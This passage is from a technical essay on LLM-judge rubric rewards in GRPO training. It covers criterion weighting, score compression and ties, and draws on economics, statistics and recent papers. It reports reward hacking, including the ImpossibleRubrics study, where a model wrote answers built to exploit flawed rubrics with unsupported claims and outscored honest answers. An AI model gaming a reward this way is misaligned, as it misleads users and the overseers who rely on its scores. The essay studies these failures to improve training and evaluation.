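The judge would not have to be very accurate to avoid this. Suppose it deducted only a fixed fraction of each answer's true shortfall from 9. If the fraction were below 20 per cent, the order would stay completely reversed, and above 40 per cent it would be completely correct. With a nominal weight of 0.5, a reasoning score that understates the differences between answers can still outweigh the communication score, provided that it isn't almost the same for every answer.

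Whether such a group makes the model worse depends on how reasoning and communication vary together. For a small amount of optimisation, the gold reward changes in proportion to its covariance with the proxy reward. When only communication scores differ, training raises the gold reward as long as each extra point of communication comes with a loss of less than 0.4 points of true reasoning on average (0.2 divided by 0.5). In the table the loss is 1.3 points, so quality falls from the start. If communication and reasoning were unrelated, the model would learn to communicate better and its reasoning would stay about the same. If the clearer answers were also better reasoned, training on communication alone would improve both.

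### Compensation, double counting and omission

In a weighted sum, a one-point gain in communication offsets a fixed loss in reasoning anywhere on the scale, even where the reasoning is so poor that better communication could not make the answer useful.

Some improvements are also easier for the model to make than others. Suppose that adding headings and a summary gains two points for communication, worth 0.4 in reward, and that half the model's answers already have them. A sounder argument gains one point for reasoning, worth 0.5, but appears in only one answer in a hundred. Almost every group of sixteen answers will contain some with headings and some without, but only about 15 per cent of groups will contain even one of the sounder arguments. The headings and summary will therefore be reinforced far more often, despite earning slightly less reward each time.

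In the results of Zeng and colleagues, one model's much higher judge score exactly offsets its lower scores on two other measures. On the broader medical dataset, the GRPO model scored 0.186 for word overlap, 0.783 for similarity in meaning and 0.649 from the judge. A model that learned only from its above-average answers scored 0.147, 0.688 and 0.783. Both have an unweighted average of 0.539.

Overlapping criteria also make the reward count the same quality more than once. A rubric might score clarity of explanation, logical structure and readable layout separately, and a single edit could improve all three scores. Two criteria with weights of 0.2 whose scores always match act like one criterion with a weight of 0.4. They contribute twice as much to the variance of the rewards as two independent criteria with the same weights. Some methods adjust the weights for such correlations.

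*The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979), a paper on predicting outcomes with simple weighted sums, gives an example from outside AI. In the 1970s, the Denver police wanted to replace their handgun ammunition. The researchers Hammond and Adelman had ballistics experts rate the available bullets on stopping effectiveness, the risk of serious injury and the risk to bystanders. Policymakers couldn't agree on the weights, so the researchers made them equal. The two risk ratings turned out to be almost perfectly correlated, so the single quality underlying them had about two thirds of the nominal weight.

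A dimension the rubric omits has a weight of zero. Zeng and colleagues gave clinical safety a weight of 25 per cent in their prompt for evaluating finished answers, but safety is not one of the four dimensions the judge scored during training. An unsafe recommendation could still lower the reward indirectly, for example by making the answer less similar to the reference. Rubrics made up mainly of presence-based criteria have a similar gap, since they give little or no weight to leaving things out.

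Omitting a dimension is a limitation of the rubric's design and a flat reasoning score is a fault in the judging, but they have the same effect within a group. In the four-answer example, leaving reasoning out of the rubric would have made no difference.

### Pay for several tasks

Economists have studied the same problem in employment contracts. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models an employer who pays a worker to divide effort among several tasks. The employer sees only noisy measures of the results and pays a fixed wage plus a commission on each measure. The commission rates correspond to the rubric's weights. The worker decides how much effort to put into each task by weighing the pay against the personal cost of the effort and the risk that noise adds to the income. The efficient contract maximises the value of the work minus the costs of effort and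 risk.

One of their examples is the dispute over paying teachers according to test scores. Tests measure basic skills but not curiosity or creative thinking, so a bonus for test results may draw effort away from the rest of teaching. If noise and risk are negligible and teachers spend some effort on both, the best commission rate on test scores is

α = B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂

B₁ and B₂ are the values of a little more effort on basic skills and on higher-order thinking, respectively. C₁₂ and C₂₂ are second derivatives of the teacher's cost of effort, and C₁₂/C₂₂ is the effort the teacher withdraws from higher-order thinking for each unit added to basic skills. If both kinds of teaching are equally valuable and an extra hour of test preparation displaces 0.6 hours of the other kind, the best rate is 40 per cent of what test preparation is worth by itself. If the two activities support each other,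 C₁₂ is negative and the best rate is higher than B₁.

In a more extreme case, the best commission is zero. Holmstrom and Milgrom describe a building contractor who divides attention between finishing on time, which the customer can measure, and care and courtesy, which the customer can't. They assume that the job is worthless without any care, that attention can move freely between the two, and that the contractor will do a certain amount of work without a bonus. If there is any bonus for punctuality, however small, the contractor puts all their attention into finishing on time. With a fixed wage, the contractor has no reason to prefer either activity and is willing to divide the work as the customer wishes. The fixed wage is therefore best, even for a contractor who doesn't mind risk.

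A language model has no aversion to effort or risk, so only the part about dividing effort applies to training. Even that part applies only if the dimensions compete, which could happen because answer length is limited or because the model's clearer answers tend to leave out steps in the argument. If the model can communicate better without reasoning worse, there is no need to weaken the incentive.

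Where the dimensions do compete, Holmstrom and Milgrom's remedy is hard to apply in GRPO. They recommend weaker rewards for what is easy to measure when something important is hard to measure. But when the responses in a group differ only in their communication scores, a smaller weight on communication doesn't change their advantages. The closest equivalent of a fixed wage would be to leave such groups out of training.

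Economists call a contract incomplete if it does not specify what should happen in every situation. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares such contracts with the reward functions of AI systems, and argues that misspecified rewards are a fundamental problem, not merely a result of poor engineering. On this view, choosing criteria and weights more carefully would reduce the gap between proxy and gold reward but could not close it.

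### Rewards that leave attributes out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, modelled what happens when a system optimises an incomplete reward for a long time. In their model, a person cares about L attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. The attributes compete for limited resources, and each has a minimum value. The reward includes only J of these attributes, where J is less than L.

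Their first theorem shows that if the system settles into a final state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum in that state. Otherwise, the system could increase its reward by slightly reducing an omitted attribute and using the freed resources for an included one. The result holds for any reward that always increases with the attributes it includes, so no choice of positive weights on those attributes can protect an omitted one.

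Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that such a final state isn't necessarily bad, and their second theorem gives the conditions under which it is. Very roughly, extreme states must be either impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. Optimising the reward then eventually pushes the person's true utility below any given level. Diminishing returns, together with some technical conditions, are enough to meet the requirement about extreme states.

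The paper illustrates its model with a system that recommends content. The system's designers care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but they reward only revenue and engagement. The squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100. In the simulation, true utility rises at first, levels off and then drops quickly. Rewarding any other pair of attributes eventually leads to the same outcome.

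In a simplified example, each attribute has a minimum of zero, and the system starts with 1 each for revenue and engagement and 7 each for diversity and well-being, for a true total of 16. As the system shifts resources towards revenue and engagement, the total rises to 20, when all four attributes equal 5, and then falls to 14.1, when revenue and engagement are both 7.1 and the other two are zero. The reward rises throughout, from 2 to 14.1.

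Rewarding revenue and engagement made sense in the first half of this process because they were scarce. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as the utility gained per unit of the limited resource spent on it. They prove that rewarding the attributes with the highest sensitivities improves utility near the current state, provided that the system doesn't waste resources. As those attributes increase, their sensitivities may fall below those of the others, and the designers then have to change the reward. In the calculation, this happens when all four attributes reach 5. Diminishing returns are therefore a reason to change the weights during training, even if they were right at the start.

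The paper's strongest conclusion does not transfer directly to scores from 1 to 10, because they cannot fall without limit. The theorems also assume that optimisation continues indefinitely, whereas a KL penalty or a short training run may stop it while the gold reward is still rising. A judge with compressed scores also usually gives very bad reasoning a lower score. If it gives 9 to every answer whose reasoning deserves at least 5 and deducts points below that, the reward discourages the model from going much below 5. This kind of ceiling therefore limits the damage to reasoning, whereas a rubric that never mentions reasoning sets no such limit.

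### The reply that weights hardly matter

Research on statistical prediction gives some reason to doubt that the choice of weights matters so much. Wainer (1976), in *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models*, considered a formula that predicts an outcome from k independent variables, all converted to the same mean and standard deviation. Wainer calculated that if the correct weights are spread evenly between 0.25 and 0.75, replacing them all with 0.5 reduces the share of variance explained by only k/96 on average. That figure appears to be too small by a factor of two, since a uniform error between −0.25 and 0.25 has a mean square of 1/48. Even with the larger figure, equal weights would reduce the variance explained by only about 6 percentage points with three variables, and by less if the variables were positively correlated.

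Dawes collected evidence from real predictions. In one study, researchers used ten variables, including test scores and peer ratings, to predict the first-year grades of 90 psychology graduate students. Equal weights gave a correlation of 0.60 with the actual grades. The best possible weights gave 0.69, and weights estimated from one set of data and tested on another gave 0.57. Even random weights with the correct signs averaged about 0.5, while two groups of human judges achieved 0.33 and 0.37. The weights mattered more in a study of psychiatric diagnoses, where equal weights gave 0.34 and estimated weights gave 0.46.

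Rankings of AI systems show a similar stability. *WorldReasonBench* (Wu, Cui et al., 2026) had a model rate generated videos and combined the ratings with weights of 0.4 for reasoning, 0.3 for consistency over time and 0.3 for visual aesthetics. It also tested the reasoning in each video separately, with questions about the video's content. The overall results for eleven video generators imply a rank correlation of about 0.85 between the two measures, and both rank the same five commercial systems above the six open ones. The order was less stable among systems of similar quality. For example, Veo 3.1 came second on the reasoning questions and fourth on the weighted score. The answers in a GRPO group all come from the same model, so they are more like these systems of similar quality than like the full set of eleven.

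The results on prediction also depend on conditions that rubric rewards often don't meet. Wainer and Dawes both require variables on a common scale, and Dawes calls it "nonsensical" to add grade averages and test scores without first putting them on one. A reward that adds raw ratings skips this step, so a dimension with tightly bunched scores loses most of its influence. Equal or approximate weights may be good enough, but only if the scores have comparable spreads.

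Both authors also exclude negative correlations between the variables. Take two standardised scores X and Y with correlation ρ. The sums X + 2Y and 2X + Y have a correlation of

(4 + 5ρ) / (5 + 4ρ)

If X and Y are unrelated, the correlation between the two totals is 0.80, the figure Dawes gives. It falls to 0.50 if ρ is −0.5 and to zero if ρ is −0.8. Two people who agreed that both qualities matter but disagreed about which matters more would then produce unrelated rankings. Training could produce such negative correlations. Among answers with equal total rewards, a higher score on one dimension requires a lower score on another, and a model that has already made all the easy improvements may only be able to trade one quality for another.

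Wainer limits the argument to people who are "interested solely in prediction". The students in Dawes's data had not tried to maximise the formula that researchers later applied to them, and the bullets in Denver could not change in response to the weights. Dawes notes that all but eight of the bullets were worse than some other bullet on both stopping effectiveness and harm, and that any weighting would have selected one of those eight. But in training, the weights influence which answers the model writes next.

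The effect of a small change in the weights depends on how the dimensions trade off against each other. Suppose an answer's true value is 0.5 times its reasoning score plus 0.2 times its communication score, and the two scores can add up to at most 10. With weights of 0.51 for reasoning and 0.49 for communication, the highest-reward answer scores 10 for reasoning and 0 for communication, and its true value is 5.0. With the weights swapped, the highest-reward answer scores 0 for reasoning and 10 for communication, and its true value is 2.0. A model that fully optimises the reward would therefore produce opposite results under the two weightings, even though the two rewards would have a correlation of 0.999 over a fixed set of answers if the scores were standardised and independent.

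Such sudden reversals happen only when the trade-off between dimensions is constant. If each further point on one dimension means giving up more of the other than the last point did, the choice of weights matters less. For example, suppose the squares of the two scores can add up to at most 100. The correct weights then lead to an answer worth 5.4, and equal weights lead to one worth 4.9, a loss of only 8 per cent. But if the judge gives every answer the same score for reasoning, the effective weight of reasoning is zero, and full optimisation leads to an answer worth 2.0, a loss of 63 per cent.

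## Measurements: how often judges' scores bunch at the top

The calculations so far assumed that scores hit a ceiling. To measure how often this happens with real judges, researchers have a judge score a fixed set of answers and compare the scores with another ranking of the same answers. Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) did this in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, using 12 judges and 5,000 prompts from a public collection of preference data. Each prompt came with two answers, one that GPT-4 preferred and one it rejected. The judges rated one answer at a time, without a reference solution, on a scale of 1 to 5 or 1 to 10.

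On the ten-point scale, the preferred answers nearly always got high scores, often above 8. The rejected answers scored only slightly lower, and two of the judges, Qwen2.5 70B and Selene-1, gave them an average between 7 and 8. Each judge rated every answer ten times, and even the most consistent judges gave their most frequent score only 70 to 80 per cent of the time. When most scores lie within a point or two of each other, that much variation can easily reverse which of two answers scores higher.

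Girrbach and colleagues report strict agreement, the share of pairs in which the preferred answer scored higher, and lenient agreement, which also counts ties as correct. The difference between the two is the tie rate. On the five-point scale, Llama 70B had 50.1 per cent strict agreement and 92.6 per cent lenient agreement, so 42.5 per cent of its pairs tied. InternLM2.5 20B had 16.9 and 85.9 per cent, so 69 per cent of its pairs tied. Averaged over all 12 judges, the tie rate was 53 per cent on the five-point scale and 36 per cent on the ten-point scale.

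### Agreement within a prompt

GRPO compares only answers to the same prompt, but judges are often checked by correlating their scores with reference labels across all prompts. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) measured how much a judge's agreement with the labels can differ between all prompts pooled together and answers to the same prompt. The data were 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare language models, with four answers to each from Llama models. GPT-5 scored every answer from 0 to 100, and the data included reference labels from 0 to 1.

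The correlation between the judge's scores and the reference labels was 0.47 across all answers, but only 0.27 after each prompt's average was subtracted from both. It fell because 74 per cent of the variance in the judge's scores, and 81 per cent of the variance in the reference labels, lay between prompts. The judge's scores were fairly good at indicating which prompts had received good answers overall, but GRPO discards that information when it subtracts the group mean.

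GPT-5 gave the same score to both answers in 66.5 per cent of the pairs, compared with 16.1 per cent for the reference labels. To measure the cost, Landesberg selected the highest-scoring of the four answers, with ties broken at random, and calculated

recovery = (quality of the judge's choice − quality of a random choice) / (quality of the best answer − quality of a random choice)

where each term is an average over prompts. Recovery was 21.0 per cent. The judge picked the best answer 31.6 per cent of the time, and guessing would have managed 25.

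Adding a deliberately unhelpful answer for each prompt raised the correlation to 0.82 and recovery to 67.2 per cent, although the judge was no better at ranking the original four. A developer who tests a judge on such easy contrasts will overestimate how well it separates the similar answers in a GRPO group.

Other judges did better or worse than GPT-5, as a comparison on 500 of the prompts shows.

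| Judge | Correlation over all answers | Correlation within a prompt | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

The correlation within a prompt was lower for all five. The range is wide enough that one judge's tie rate or recovery figure is little help in predicting another's, particularly a newer judge's.

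The test most like GRPO was a pilot in which all four answers to a prompt came from the same model under the same instructions. GPT-4.1-mini gave both answers the same score in 69.4 per cent of pairs and recovered 2.2 per cent of the possible gain, with GPT-5.2 as the reference. The pilot had only 24 prompts, so the exact figures are unreliable.

### Four possible causes

Scores can bunch near the top because the scale is too coarse, the judge is lenient, the criteria are easy to meet, or the answers really are good. Several of these causes may apply at once, and the scores alone are not enough to distinguish them. Testing for each cause requires a different experiment.

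| Possible cause | Experiment | Result that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Coarse scale | The same judge scores the same answers more finely or compares them in pairs | Most former ties now come out in the right order |
| Lenient judge | Human graders apply the same criteria to the same answers | The judge credits criteria that the graders say the answers don't meet |
| Easy criteria | The same judge applies a more demanding rubric to the same answers | The scores spread out and agree with an independent measure of quality |
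| Good answers | Independent graders compare the answers, and the judge also scores versions with known flaws | The graders find few differences, and the flawed versions score clearly lower |

If the finer scores in the first experiment put previously tied answers in the right order only about half the time, the judge can't tell those answers apart, and a better scale won't help.

### Finer scores

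The simplest way to get finer scores is a longer scale. When Girrbach and colleagues moved from five points to ten, every judge gave fewer ties. On average, strict agreement with GPT-4's preferences rose by 9.4 percentage points, but outright disagreement rose by 8.2. If a coin toss decides the remaining ties, the judges' average accuracy is 60 per cent on the five-point scale and 61 per cent on the ten-point scale. Llama 70B's accuracy rises from 71 to 75 per cent, so the longer scale did bring out some real distinctions. InternLM2.5's is 51 per cent on both scales, hardly better than guessing, so its ties on the five-point scale had hidden almost no real distinctions.

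A judge may also leave most of a long scale unused. In Landesberg's main experiment, GPT-5 could return any number from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different values.

Girrbach and colleagues therefore looked at what happens inside the judge just before it writes a rating. At that point the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, including each number on the scale. Their first method averages the numbers, weighted by these probabilities:

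score = Σₙ n × p(n)

where n runs over the ratings on the scale. Suppose a judge assigns a probability of 0.6 to a rating of 8 and 0.4 to a rating of 9 for one answer, and 0.9 and 0.1 for another. The most likely rating is 8 in both cases, but the weighted scores are 8.4 and 8.1. They also stay the same from run to run, because the method doesn't sample a rating. The second method asks whether the answer is good and uses the probability of "yes" as the score. The third trains a probe, a small classifier that predicts an answer's quality from the judge's internal activations.

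The team tested these methods on ten sets of answer pairs, breaking ties at random. The weighted scores raised average accuracy from 0.74 to 0.80 with the judge Phi-4, from 0.76 to 0.80 with Llama 70B and from 0.78 to 0.82 with Selene-1, but lowered it from 0.74 to 0.64 with Qwen3 14B. They failed completely with Prometheus, a model trained specifically for judging, because it didn't follow the new prompt. The probes raised accuracy with both Qwen3 14B, to 0.78, and Prometheus, from 0.66 on the ten-point scale to 0.73. The probability of "yes" helped with Qwen3 14B and Phi-4, but not with Llama 70B or Selene-1.

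Ranking a longer list of answers is closer to what GRPO needs. For 1,000 prompts, Girrbach and colleagues collected answers from 22 models and compared each judge's ranking with GPT-5-mini's. Using weighted scores instead of whole-number ratings raised the rank correlation from 0.30 to 0.45 for Llama 70B and from 0.40 to 0.48 for Selene-1. The weighted scores therefore captured some information that the whole-number ratings lost, but the resulting rankings still differed greatly from GPT-5-mini's.

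Some of the new scores were still compressed. Weighted ratings from Llama 70B and Selene-1 varied little, and the probabilities of "yes" clustered near 0 and 1. Girrbach and colleagues note that rescaling can spread such scores out without changing their order. GRPO already does this rescaling, so finer scores help only if the small differences between them are correct.

Landesberg showed the judge two answers side by side. On 7,000 pairs, GPT-5's tie rate dropped from 59.8 to 3.9 per cent and recovery rose from 21.1 to 61.2 per cent. In 3,662 of these pairs, the answers had previously received equal scores even though the reference preferred one. GPT-5 now picked a winner in nearly all of them and was right 78.5 per cent of the time. This is strong evidence that the judge could tell the answers apart. It doesn't prove that the scale caused the ties, because the second answer also gave the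 judge something to compare against.

Pairwise judging did worse than scoring answers separately in a stricter test, in which the judge compared each of four answers with the other three. With GPT-4.1-mini, recovery was 12.3 per cent for pairwise judging and 26.2 per cent for separate scoring. With GPT-5, it was 68.6 and 79.8 per cent. These tests had only 100 and 40 prompts respectively, but they suggest that pairwise judging may not always help.

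Like the longer scale, averaging repeated scores broke most ties but improved accuracy only slightly. Over 500 prompts, averaging five scores reduced the share of prompts with a tie for first place from 99 to 29 per cent, while accuracy rose from 48.4 to 51.4 per cent.

### High scores that may be deserved

In Landesberg's data, 16.1 per cent of the pairs had equal reference labels. If those labels are right, equal quality could explain at most about a quarter of the judge's ties. In other tasks, more of the high scores may be correct.

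Fahimi, Pottanigari and colleagues (2026), in *Preserving What Matters*, found scores bunched near the top of the scale while choosing a model to summarise documents in a commercial product. A judge rated the summaries for faithfulness, completeness, understandability and freedom from hallucination (invented content). On summaries of 445 contracts, scored from 0 to 1, the averages of eight models differed by 0.182 for completeness but by only 0.057 for faithfulness and 0.002 for freedom from hallucination. The team found the same pattern in three public collections of scientific papers, government reports and patents, where five models had overall averages between 9.00 and 9.55 out of 10 and none averaged less than 9.97 for freedom from hallucination.

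These are averages for whole models, so they don't show how often individual summaries tie. But if the average hallucination score is 9.97 out of 10, at most 3 per cent of the summaries can have lost a full point. Within a GRPO group, the hallucination score would usually be the same, or nearly the same, for every summary.

Perhaps it should be, if the models rarely invent anything when they have the source document in front of them. Fahimi and colleagues stress that compressed scores don't imply equal quality, and they designed a more demanding measure. A language model first lists the facts in the source and labels each as a main point or a supporting detail. The score for preserving facts is then

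(main facts kept / all main facts) × (1 − supporting facts kept / all supporting facts)

On the contracts, the eight models' averages on this measure ranged from 0.16 to 0.50.

The wider spread alone doesn't show that the old criteria were too easy, because the team did not check the new scores against human preferences. Those scores may not reflect quality. On a set of 235 screenshots, summaries written by people scored 0.40, lower than those from seven of the eight models. The formula also gives zero to any summary that keeps every supporting detail, even an excellent one. A new rubric can easily produce more varied scores, but the variation is useful for training only if it reflects quality.

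The judge in this study did use the lower half of the scale when models had to summarise groups of related documents in 100 words. The models' average overall scores fell from 9.1–9.4 to 4.2–6.8. The low scores weren't reliable either. According to Fahimi and colleagues, hallucination scores dropped by about five points because the judge mistook omitted details for unsupported claims, although the models had not started inventing things. The model that broke the word limit most often received the highest overall score.

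### Leniency in long lists of rules

A judge may apply a criterion less strictly when it reads the whole rubric at once than when it sees that criterion alone. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, tested this with six judges, 500 conversations and 57 rules. The rules came from a simplified version of the Model Spec, OpenAI's description of how its models should behave. Each judge decided whether a conversation broke a rule, once with only that rule in the request and once with all 57.

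The rate of reported violations changed significantly for 65 to 79 per cent of the rules, depending on the judge, and was nearly always lower when the judge was given the full list. Many of the largest shifts were in rules about style, such as being concise, creative or warm. All six judges also reported fewer violations of the rule to respect the letter and spirit of instructions, which is among the Spec's highest-ranking rules.

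In a post on a Princeton University blog, Liao, Nadeem and colleagues describe a parent who asks whether melatonin is safe for a 10-year-old. The answer calls melatonin generally safe and suggests trying it for a few weeks, without recommending a doctor. Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged this as a violation of the rule against regulated advice when given only that rule, but found no violations when given the whole list of rules.

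The researchers also counted how often the verdict on the whole list contradicted the separate verdicts, for instance by finding no violation when at least one rule, judged alone, had been found broken. This happened in roughly 10 to 30 per cent of conversations with two rules and 40 to 80 per cent with 57. Part of the increase arises because more separate judgements give more chances for a false alarm. If each judgement had a 2 per cent chance of a false alarm, independent of the others, 57 judgements would produce at least one in 68 per cent of conversations. The rule-by-rule comparison is therefore better evidence of leniency than the rise in contradictions, but it shows only that judges are more lenient with the full list than with single rules. Because there are no correct verdicts to compare with, the separate judgements could equally be too strict.

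Making the judge rule on every item before giving its overall verdict reduced contradictions for three judges but increased them for two. Liao and colleagues had more success training the judge, which cut one model's contradiction rate from 71 to 38 per cent, and rewriting the rules to state which take priority.

The difference matters when choosing between explicit and implicit aggregation. Sending each criterion to the judge in a separate request, as HealthBench's grading procedure does, avoids the effect of the list but takes more requests. If leniency differs from rule to rule, as it did in this study, it can also change the effective weights. For example, a judge that no longer detects wordiness when given the full list will give nearly every answer the same mark for concision.

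### Criteria that wrong answers can meet

A judge can also apply a rubric correctly and still give full marks to a bad answer, if the rubric rewards the wrong thing. In *ImpossibleRubrics*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) looked for such cases in tasks that no honest answer can complete. One task is to give a single probability that the drug ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes, using only documents that report no trials of prevention.

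Eleven language models each wrote rubrics for 150 of these tasks, using a prompt that did not mention that the tasks were impossible. Claude Opus 5 then read each rubric and wrote an answer designed to score as high as possible. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored this answer and an honest one from 0 to 100. A rubric counted as exploited if the designed answer made claims the evidence didn't support and still scored at least as high as the honest one.

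In the ivermectin example, a rubric written by Claude Sonnet gave full marks on one criterion for the answer "0.0%", as if a lack of trials meant a probability of zero. The designed answer gave that figure and scored 100, while the honest answer, which explained that the documents contained no such probability, scored 36.

Between 8 and 26 per cent of the rubrics were open to such exploitation, depending on which model wrote them. On 45 harder tasks, selected because earlier rubrics had failed on them, the rate was 36 to 98 per cent. The researchers then wrote rubrics for these tasks directly from a list of the claims that the evidence permitted, and found no exploitation in any of the 45. Since the attacker and the judge were unchanged, this points to the rubrics' criteria as the cause, not the judge. Replacing the judge in 60 cases also changed no verdicts, although only 10 of those cases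 contained a dishonest answer.

The result of zero is less independent than it looks, because the list used to write the better rubrics also determined which answers counted as dishonest. The overall rates also depend on which model checks for dishonesty. On the same 45 answers, with the same scores, three checkers produced exploitation rates of 33, 67 and 76 per cent.

The rubrics did much better without an attacker. Qin and colleagues had a model write five answers to each of 18 hard tasks without seeing the rubric. In 13 tasks at least one answer was honest, and in all 13 the highest-scoring answer was honest. The other five tasks had no honest answer to select. A faulty criterion evidently does little harm as long as the model doesn't write answers that exploit it, as Shang and colleagues' theorem about improbable answers would suggest.

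### Whether the dimensions are distinct

Weighting reasoning against communication makes sense only if the judge can score them separately. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, examined this on Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult user requests. Four judges compared models' answers with those of a baseline model on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and then gave an overall verdict. The researchers fitted a formula that predicts the verdict from the five scores, their squares and their products.

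The formula left 26 per cent of the variance in the verdicts unexplained for GPT-4o-mini, 45 per cent for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 52 to 61 per cent for QwQ-32B and 71 to 90 per cent for DeepSeek-R1-32B. Some of this may be legitimate, because the prompt told the judges to consider how much each criterion mattered in the given domain, whereas the formula uses the same weights for every request. The researchers also recorded "no preference" whenever they couldn't extract a verdict from the judge's output. Still, a developer who writes weights into the prompt and asks for one overall rating can't assume that the rating follows them. If the judge scores each dimension and a program computes the weighted sum, the weights at least apply exactly.

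The second finding is a problem for both methods. For most pairs of criteria, the rank correlation between their scores was above 0.93. If two standardised scores have a correlation of 0.93, doubling the weight of the first produces almost the same totals as doubling the weight of the second. The two sets of totals have a correlation of 0.99, by the formula from the discussion of Wainer and Dawes. Whether reasoning has a weight of 0.5 or 0.3 therefore matters little when the criteria are this strongly correlated.

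That would be reassuring if answers good in one respect were nearly always good in the others. But the judge may instead form a general impression and repeat it under each heading, which psychologists call the halo effect in human raters. A score labelled "reasoning" may then mostly reflect polished writing, and its weight adds to the influence of style. To test this, one could insert a reasoning error into a well-written answer and see whether only the reasoning score drops. When Feuer and colleagues had the judges score each criterion in isolation, the scores changed considerably but the ranking of the models did not.

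Their benchmark compares different models, and a stronger model tends to be better at most things. Sixteen answers from one model to one prompt could have more distinct strengths and weaknesses, so the weights could matter more in a GRPO group than the correlations suggest. Landesberg's results show that agreement across a whole dataset can be very different from agreement within a prompt.

### From fixed answers to training

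None of these measurements tracks a model as it trains on the judge's scores. Landesberg limits the claims to selecting among existing answers and presents the implications for training as an analogy. Girrbach and colleagues leave for future research whether their finer scores resist reward hacking, and Liao and colleagues leave for future research how a more consistent judge affects the model it trains.

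A fixed set of answers also represents the model at only one moment, so a tie rate measured at the start of training can be too low for later stages. The model may also begin to write kinds of answers that the test set didn't contain. In the small test by Qin and colleagues, the rubrics picked out the honest answers when a model wrote without seeing the rubrics, but this doesn't show whether they would still do so after a thousand updates towards higher scores. Repeating the measurement on answers from later stages of training would catch some of these changes.

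Accuracy on fixed answers also doesn't show whether the judge's errors follow a pattern. Suppose two judges each rank 60 per cent of close pairs correctly, but one errs at random and the other errs mostly in favour of longer answers. Only the second will keep reinforcing length. A developer can check for such patterns before training, but only for those someone has thought of.

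## Training runs: when the judge stops telling answers apart

Researchers have to train a model on compressed scores to find out what those scores do to it. The clearest test would compare two judges that make the same kinds of mistakes, only one of which bunches its scores near the top, and would record the spread of scores within groups until training ends. Three studies from 2026 do part of this.

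### A judge that gave nearly everything full marks

Han, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Is Not Enough*, divided problem-solving between two models. A planner writes out the reasoning, and an executor reads it and writes the final program or answer. Training changes only the planner. Their method, TraceLift, gives each piece of reasoning the reward

reward = 0.5X + 0.5 × m × u

X is 1 if the executor's result passes the tests and 0 if it fails. The score m is the quality of the reasoning, rated from 0 to 1. The uplift u is the executor's success rate with the reasoning minus its success rate without it, each estimated from three attempts.

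Suppose the executor's program passes, and the executor succeeds in all three attempts with the reasoning but in only one of three without it, so u is 0.67. Sound reasoning with a quality score of 0.9 gets a reward of 0.80, and flawed reasoning with a score of 0.3 gets 0.60, even though the executor did equally well with both. If a judge gives both full marks, both get 0.83, and the reward gives the planner no incentive to produce the sound version.

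In the main experiments, the quality score came from a reward model that Han and colleagues trained on 6,000 mathematics and programming problems. Each problem had one sound line of reasoning and several versions with a planted error, such as a wrong operation or a missing special case. For comparison, the team replaced this reward model with an LLM judge, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which applied the same rubric without special training.

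The judge gave the maximum score to 573 of 600 logged samples (95.5 per cent). The mean score was 0.990, so the other 27 samples averaged about 0.78. If the lower scores were distributed at random, 69 per cent of groups of eight would contain only maximum scores.

A lemma in the paper describes the limiting case, in which the judge gives every answer in a group the same score c. The expected reward is then

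0.5(1 + c) × q − 0.5c × q₀

where q is the executor's probability of success with this particular reasoning and q₀ is its probability of success with none. Within a group, q₀ and c are the same for every answer, so the expected reward ranks the answers exactly as q does. Under GRPO, the judge then contributes nothing to the ranking, so training with a saturated judge should give about the same result as training on the tests alone.

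The results for Qwen2.5-7B on four programming benchmarks roughly bear this out. The table gives the percentage of problems solved at the first attempt.

| Benchmark | Before training | Tests only | With LLM judge | With trained reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 68.9 | 70.1 | 67.1 | 72.6 |
| HumanEval+ | 60.4 | 61.6 | 62.2 | 64.0 |
| MBPP | 58.0 | 59.0 | 58.8 | 61.2 |
| LiveCodeBench | 29.5 | 32.8 | 31.8 | 36.0 |
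| All problems | 50.5 | 52.3 | 51.5 | 54.9 |

The judge run finished 0.7 points below the run on tests alone, or about nine problems in roughly 1,200, which could easily be chance. It was still a point above the untrained model. This is evidence that the signal was lost, but it doesn't show that the model got worse by gaming its judge. The reward left little room for gaming because persuasive reasoning that doesn't help the executor has zero uplift, so its quality score adds nothing to the reward.

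The high scores were probably not deserved. Even after training, the executor solved only about half of the benchmark problems. It will have caused some of the failures itself, but it is still unlikely that 95.5 per cent of the plans were flawless. The wording of the rubric doesn't seem to be the main cause of the high scores. When a language model applied a similar rubric to mathematical reasoning with planted errors, and could see the correct answer, its average scores ranged from only 0.23 to 0.37 across the different kinds of error.

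Compression's share of the 3.3-point gap between the judge and the trained reward model is harder to determine, because replacing one with the other changed the accuracy of the scores as well as their spread. On held-out mathematics problems, the reward model scored sound reasoning above flawed reasoning in 99 per cent of pairs, with mean scores of 0.93 and 0.27. But the errors in those pairs were planted. The planner's own attempts may differ less, so the reward model's scores for them may have been closer together. The comparison is also sensitive to other settings. Estimating the uplift from five attempts instead of three lowered the average by 1.7 points, about half as much as switching to the judge did.

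Han and colleagues attribute the judge's poor result to saturation in one passage and to noisy scores in another, and both explanations may be right. If the executor does equally well with every answer in a group and the uplift isn't zero, one stray deduction is the only difference between the answers' rewards, and GRPO turns it into a full-sized update.

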